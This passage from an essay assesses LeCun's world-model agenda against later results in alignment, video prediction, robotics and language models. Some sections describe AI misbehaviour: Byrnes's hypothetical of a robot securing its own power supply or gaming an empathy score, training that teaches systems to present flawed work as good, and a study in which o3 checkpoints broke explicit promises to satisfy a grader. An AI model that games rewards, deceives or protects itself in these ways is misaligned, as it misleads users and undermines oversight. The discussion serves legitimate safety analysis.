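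Nick Bostrom had already given a reason why even intelligent people might leave out safeguards. In the superintelligence session on the afternoon of LeCun's talk, Bostrom (2017), in *Interactions Between the AI Control Problem and the Governance Problem*, argued that human-level AI would probably lead to superintelligence. He wanted researchers to solve control and governance as well as intelligence, and his list of technical topics included inverse reinforcement learning. He also asked what would happen if safety took extra work after a machine was complete, or made it perform worse at first. A developer with a two-year lead could accept the delay, but one with no lead could not, and complete openness would eliminate every lead. Bostrom still recommended openness for the time being.

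### From instinct to guardrails

LeCun kept the two-part objective in his 2022 paper but changed the purpose of the trainable part, shifting the emphasis from learned values to built-in ones. The total cost is now the sum of a hardwired intrinsic cost and a trainable critic, whose main job is to forecast the intrinsic cost. A memory stores past states with the intrinsic costs that followed, and the critic learns to predict those costs from the states by minimising the squared error. So it mostly learns when the machine's built-in discomforts will occur, not what its trainers value. Inverse reinforcement learning remains as the last of four ways to specify an agent's behaviour, and can add a part to the critic. However, *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023), a set of notes on the design, describes changes in the critic as the influence of culture, norms and other people.

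That made the contents of the built-in part much more important. LeCun's suggestions included pain, hunger and curiosity, as well as pleasure in human company and in the joy of people nearby. He insisted that neither learning nor "external modifications" should be able to alter the intrinsic cost, so that the machine could not drift towards bad behaviour. This is hard to reconcile with his assurance in 2019 that people could directly modify a machine's intrinsic objective if something went wrong. The safeguards could also be weakened without altering the terms themselves, because another module sets the weight of each term to suit the task, and a term with a weight near zero has almost no effect.

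In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, the AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes objected that LeCun had not explained how to build an intrinsic cost that makes a machine care about people. He pointed out that hunger alone would give a robot a reason to secure its own power supply in case people declined to recharge it. He guessed that engineers might build in empathy by having people label video frames for joy, praise and pain, training a network to reproduce the labels, and freezing it inside the machine. Such a network might score a room of people very highly even if they were strapped to beds and drugged into gratitude. The machine might also find that films with certain odd textures score better than any real person. Both examples are speculative, and Byrnes admitted that LeCun might have had another method in mind. But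 the difficulty follows from the design, because a planner searches for whatever scores best, including cases that the labelled examples never covered.

Later versions of LeCun's proposal rely even more on the fixed part of the objective. *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024) pairs a task objective, which measures the distance to the goal, with immutable "guardrail" objectives that apply to every step of a plan. He wanted machines to be safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". In August 2025 Geoffrey Hinton proposed giving AI a "maternal instinct" so that it would protect people as a mother protects a baby (Rogelberg, 2025). According to The Decoder, LeCun called this a simplified version of his own idea and named subservience to humans and empathy as guardrails, along with simple rules such as not running people over. A robot could check its predictions against the simple rules fairly directly,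 but empathy and subservience require it to judge what people feel and want, which is the problem the trainable objective was meant to solve in 2017.

### Machines that learn to please the grader

Researchers continued to work on learning objectives from people, but without LeCun's architecture. Later in 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They asked people to compare pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour, trained a network to predict which clip people would prefer, and used its predictions as the agent's reward. A later version of this method became a standard way to train chatbots. The method supports LeCun's belief that a machine can learn an objective that nobody has written down. Its weakness is that people can reward only what they see. Garber and colleagues cite research showing that this kind of training can lead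 a system to present work that looks good but has hidden flaws.

A system can also come to treat the score itself as the target. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in its reinforcement learning. A model that seeks a high score behaves the same as one that does what its developers intend whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell them apart, the researchers trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

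The version of o3 from late in training broke its promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. The earlier version broke its promise 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. Across 14 coding tests, the models' tendency to favor the grader over users or developers also rose on average during training, though the trend varied by test. These versions had received no safety training, so the figures do not describe a released product. "Grader" here means any automated process that scores a model, whether or not it learned from people. Unlike LeCun's proposed agent, o3 does not plan with a world model.

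The result is still relevant to both Asilomar proposals. Russell had warned that a machine might seize control of its reward signal, and wanted it to treat the signal as evidence about what people value instead of something to maximise. The later version of o3 behaved more like a maximiser. LeCun's agent would be one by design, since it chooses whatever its objective scores best, and a trainable objective that is slightly wrong would produce plans that are wrong in the same way. Højmark and colleagues argue that more training examples may not reveal the error, because a model that correctly guesses what the grader will reward gets full marks.

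## Did prediction turn out to be what AI was missing?

At Asilomar, LeCun expected machines to get most of their knowledge from unlabelled data, thought GANs would make this possible, and gave reinforcement learning only a small role. He was right about unlabelled data, but the great success came with text, while he was working mainly on video.

### Learning from text

When LeCun listed the blanks that a machine should learn to fill, he included missing stretches of text. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, get most of their knowledge by filling in this kind of blank. The first stage of their training, pretraining, works like this:

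1. A program cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
2. The network reads some of the text and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.
3. An algorithm looks up the token that actually comes next. If the network gave it probability *p*, the penalty is −log₂ *p*, which is 1 bit for a probability of one half and about 10 bits for one in a thousand.
4. The algorithm adjusts the network's settings slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats the process on more text.

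Over a text of *N* tokens, training therefore minimises

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log_2 p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

Learning grammar lowers a network's penalty at first, but learning what happens to falling glasses also helps it continue "the glass slid off the table and". According to LeCun's lecture slides *World Models* (2026), a typical model is trained on 30 trillion tokens of text, which a person would need 400,000 years to read. Developers then train the model further on human examples, ratings and rewards, but with far less data.

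This is predictive learning on the scale LeCun had in mind, but he wanted machines to learn how the world works by observing it. A language model learns that glasses break from people who saw it happen and wrote it down.

Within a few years, language models could solve most Winograd schemas, the puzzles LeCun had used to illustrate common sense. The best program in a 2016 contest resolved 58% of the ambiguous pronouns. OpenAI's GPT-2 resolved about 71% of a standard set of schemas in 2019 without training on such puzzles, and GPT-3 reached 88% a year later. Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who had helped devise the challenge, co-wrote a 2022 paper that declared it defeated.

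Some of that success came from shortcuts. Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues suspected this in 2019, so they collected 44,000 new schemas and filtered out those that could be solved by word associations. A model that scored 90% on the original schemas scored 79% on theirs, while people scored 94%. By 2023 GPT-4 had reached about 87%, so larger models closed much of the gap. LeCun has also shifted a little. In his September 2026 keynote at ECCV, a computer vision conference, he granted that AI systems have a very basic form of common sense, though nothing like that of people or animals.

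### What replaced GANs

GANs led image generation for about four more years, until diffusion models overtook them. In 2021, Prafulla Dhariwal and Alex Nichol of OpenAI published a comparison titled "Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis". Diffusion and a close relative, flow matching, are now the methods for making photorealistic video, according to the survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026).

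To train a diffusion model, engineers add random noise to a real picture and have a network estimate the original. To generate a picture, they start with pure noise, move it a small step towards the network's estimate, and repeat. They usually train the network to minimize squared error, which made early video predictions blurry. It causes much less blur here because the network doesn't have to determine the whole picture in one step.

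In the earlier example, a quantity is either −1 or +1. If noise with standard deviation σ changes it to the value *x*, the estimate with the lowest squared error is tanh(*x*/σ²), which always lies between −1 and +1. When *x* is 0.5, the estimate is 0.12 if σ is 2, 0.46 if σ is 1, and 0.96 if σ is 0.5. The network's estimate therefore stays near 0, midway between the two possible values, when the noise is heavy, and approaches +1 as the noise falls. Other random starts would have led to −1. The method also avoids training two networks against each other, which was what made GANs so hard to train.

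So LeCun was right that a video predictor should produce one plausible future instead of the average of all of them, but he backed the wrong method. In his 2026 slides, he advises researchers to abandon generative models altogether, including GANs and diffusion models. To show that predicting pixels gives blurry results, he cites the same two studies he presented at Asilomar, on sports videos and falling blocks. Both predate the diffusion models that now produce sharp video, so they are poor evidence about what pixel prediction can do today.

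His better argument is that much of the detail in a video, like the flicker of leaves, is unpredictable and unimportant. A video generator has to invent it, but a robot planning to pick up a cup can usually ignore it.

### Predicting a summary

LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts an abstract summary of the missing data instead of the data itself. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, a paper that LeCun co-authored at Meta, trained one on more than a million hours of internet video:

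1. A program cuts a clip into small blocks, each 16 pixels square and two frames long, and hides some of them.
2. A network called the encoder turns the visible blocks into lists of numbers, which serve as the summary.
3. A second network, the predictor, receives this summary and the positions of the hidden blocks, and predicts the summary of each one.
4. A slowly changing copy of the encoder processes the whole clip and supplies the correct summaries.
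5. An algorithm adjusts the encoder and the predictor to reduce the difference.

If the encoder gave every clip the same summary, the predictor would always be right, but the system would have learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse. Assran and colleagues prevented it by never adjusting the copy of the encoder directly. The copy's settings are a running average of the encoder's past settings, which keeps the two networks from simply converging on one summary for every clip.

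The encoder learned a good deal about movement. The researchers froze it and trained a small classifier on top, this time with labels. The classifier named the action correctly in 77.3% of clips from Something-Something v2, a collection where motion matters more than objects. The best competing video encoder in their tests scored 69.7%. On kitchen videos, the system had to predict what the cook would do one second later. The right answer was among its top five guesses 39.7% of the time, up from 27.6% for the previous best system. *V-JEPA 2.1* (Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues, 2026) raised these scores only slightly, to 77.7% and 40.8%, but improved a robot's success at grasping by 20 percentage points.

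Predicting pixels may not be the mistake LeCun takes it for. In *Rethinking JEPA* (2026), Li, Huang and colleagues, working at Apple, trained one network to predict pixels, froze it, and trained a second network to predict the first one's summaries. The second network beat V-JEPA 2 on tests of video understanding and needed less computing to reach a given accuracy. Summaries were still good targets for prediction, but they came from a network that had learned by predicting pixels.

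### Planning with a robot arm

Assran and colleagues also built something close to the agent that LeCun had sketched in 2017. They kept the encoder frozen and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, together with the arm's movements. This gave them a world model that predicts how the summary of a scene will change after an action. They specified each task with a picture of the desired result. The planner then looks for the actions *a* that minimise

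$$\lVert P(a;\, s, z) - z_{\text{goal}} \rVert_1,$$

where *P* is the predictor, *s* the position of the arm, *z* the summary of what the camera sees and *z*goal the summary of the target picture. It samples 800 candidates, keeps the best, samples again around them, and repeats this ten times. It replans after every action, as in LeCun's 2022 design. The objective here is only the distance to a picture, with no safeguards and nothing learned from a trainer.

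The robots worked in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. They picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials, and did the same with a box in 65%. A system trained to imitate human operators succeeded in 15% and 10%. Cosmos, a diffusion-based video generator, failed every pick-and-place trial when used as the world model, and took four minutes to choose each action, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2. That supports LeCun's view that a planner doesn't need realistic pictures. But the JEPA team ran the comparison itself, believed it was the first to control a robot with Cosmos, and could test only a tenth as many candidate actions with it. The researchers also helped the JEPA robots by trying several camera positions until they found one that worked, and by supplying two intermediate pictures for each pick-and-place task.

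The strongest successor so far is RoboJEPA, which Meta released in October 2026, after LeCun had left. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez et al., 2026) used far more robot data and a much larger predictor, and gave the planner only one picture, showing the final result.

| | V-JEPA 2 | RoboJEPA |
|---|---|---|
| Settings in the predictor | 300 million | 8 billion |
| Robot data with recorded actions | under 62 hours, one type of robot | 6,692 hours, 12 types |
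| Pictures per pick-and-place task | 3 | 1 |
| Grasping an object | 65% (cup), 25% (box) | 67% |
| Lifting an object | no result | 50% |
| Pick-and-place | 80% (cup), 65% (box) | 27% |

RoboJEPA scored lower on pick-and-place mostly because the test was harder. Its planner had to work out the intermediate steps alone. Zholus and colleagues also tested π0.5, a model that takes written instructions and imitates demonstrations. It succeeded at 53% of pick-and-place trials but only 5% of grasps and no lifts, perhaps because its training data contained few instructions to lift things.

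The more encouraging result for LeCun is that RoboJEPA's prediction errors fell predictably as the researchers used more computing power, and better predictions led to better plans. Abilities appeared in a sensible order: moving the arm, carrying an object, getting around an obstacle, then pushing an object to a target. But the errors had almost stopped falling by the end. Zholus and colleagues think further progress will probably need more varied robot data, which is expensive to collect.

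### How small was the cherry?

LeCun had called reinforcement learning the cherry on the cake and said that its model-free form, which uses no world model, didn't really work outside games.

Since 2024, developers have used model-free reinforcement learning to train language models to reason. OpenAI released the first widely used example, o1, that September. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described a simple version of the method, in which a pretrained model attempts a mathematics problem several times, writing out its reasoning. A program checks the final answers, and an algorithm makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of reasoning that led to correct ones. DeepSeek's model improved from about 16% correct to more than 70% on problems from an American mathematics competition. Developers now use much the same method to train agents to write software and operate computers.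 This is useful work outside games, so LeCun's remark was too dismissive.

His ordering holds up better, because reinforcement learning depends on what the model already knows. A model that solves a problem on one attempt in six has a 95% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, and the algorithm can learn from the difference between its good and bad answers. If the model succeeded only once in a million attempts, that chance would be about 0.002%, and it would almost never receive a reward. Pretraining makes successes common enough to reinforce. DeepSeek also used only about a twentieth as much computing for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. That share has since grown at other companies. When xAI introduced Grok 4 in July 2025, it said that it had used about the same amount of computing for both.

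Physical robots are a harder test of LeCun's remark. In 2023, researchers in Zurich used model-free reinforcement learning to train a racing drone that won most of its races against three human champions. But the drone learned by trial and error in a simulator that engineers had built and then corrected with data from real flights. LeCun now asks why AI agents need either massive simulation or enormous numbers of examples to imitate, and he is more hostile to reinforcement learning than he was in 2017. In his 2026 slides, he recommends planning with a world model and using reinforcement learning only to correct that model or the critic when a plan's outcome differs from the prediction.

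### LeCun's case against language models

LeCun founded AMI Labs in Paris to build world models. The company has raised $1.03 billion, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). It has kept much of its progress secret, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch article. So the best public evidence for his approach still comes from Meta.

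In talks in 2025 and 2026, LeCun recommended language models for writing code and finding information, according to a CEO Interviews profile, but denied that they lead to human-level intelligence. In his April 2026 slides, he told anyone interested in human-level AI not to work on language models. At a conference that July, he called them "completely useless, essentially" for video and industrial sensor data, as French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* reports.

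The disagreement is partly about what intelligence is. LeCun defines it as the ability to handle new tasks with little or no training, not a large collection of trained skills. He argues that a language model reacts to its input by producing the next token and cannot imagine the effects of an action. He sees the reasoning a model writes out as a way to compensate for this.

Results from late 2026 are hard to square with the broader parts of this argument. In October OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science, with a version for the proof-checking program Lean. LeCun grants that AI can do mathematics, but an unsolved conjecture has no known proof to imitate. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also did very well on ARC-AGI-3, a test that puts a system in unfamiliar environments. Gary Marcus, another longstanding critic of language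 models, quotes the test's organisers in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). They found that Astra beat human performance on 96% of the levels and wrote itself a compact model of how each environment worked. Marcus called this vindicating for people who had argued for explicit world models, though he wanted to know how robust the ability was. If a language model can build a world model when a task requires one, LeCun may be right that intelligent machines need world models but wrong that this takes a different architecture.

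Language models have also begun to control robots. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested them on a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and a camera in its head. Each model practised a task five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, then tried the task in ten new scenes. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes and was perfect at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a moving cart.

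The evidence from physical robots is similar, and by November the claim "completely useless", already a strong one in July, was wrong. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra completed 41.2% of trials across 16 tasks on real two-armed robots. Its predecessor had completed 19.6% two months earlier. The new model also unfolded a T-shirt, which no system had done in 143 earlier attempts. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks general language models first and second in an index of robot control, ahead of every system designed for robots.

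### The dishwasher and the driving lesson

LeCun's strongest reply is about everyday physical work. He says a ten-year-old can clear the table and fill a dishwasher the first time somebody asks, and that no robot comes close. In the humanoid test, which included a dishwasher, all the models together got only five dishes into the rack in 90 episodes, and no episode ended with any laundry in the washing machine. Playground also found that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved. LeCun's argument predicts failures like these, though progress is fast enough that they may not last.

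He also still uses the example of learning to drive. A teenager learns in about 20 hours, while companies with billions of hours of driving data still have no car that can drive itself everywhere. He said at ECCV that the cars that come closest depend on a lot of hand engineering, including explicit world models.

The comparison overstates how quickly the teenager learns, because it leaves out 17 years of experience with moving objects before the first lesson. A language model that practises a task five times has also had a great deal of earlier training. A fair comparison would count the earlier learning as well as the practice, and by that measure LeCun's own method does not yet look efficient. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours. V-JEPA 2 learned from more than 60 times as much video, and robots using it still failed to grasp a box in three out of four trials.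 Perhaps internet video is a poor substitute for a child's experience, because a child can touch things, a doubt Bengio had raised at Asilomar.
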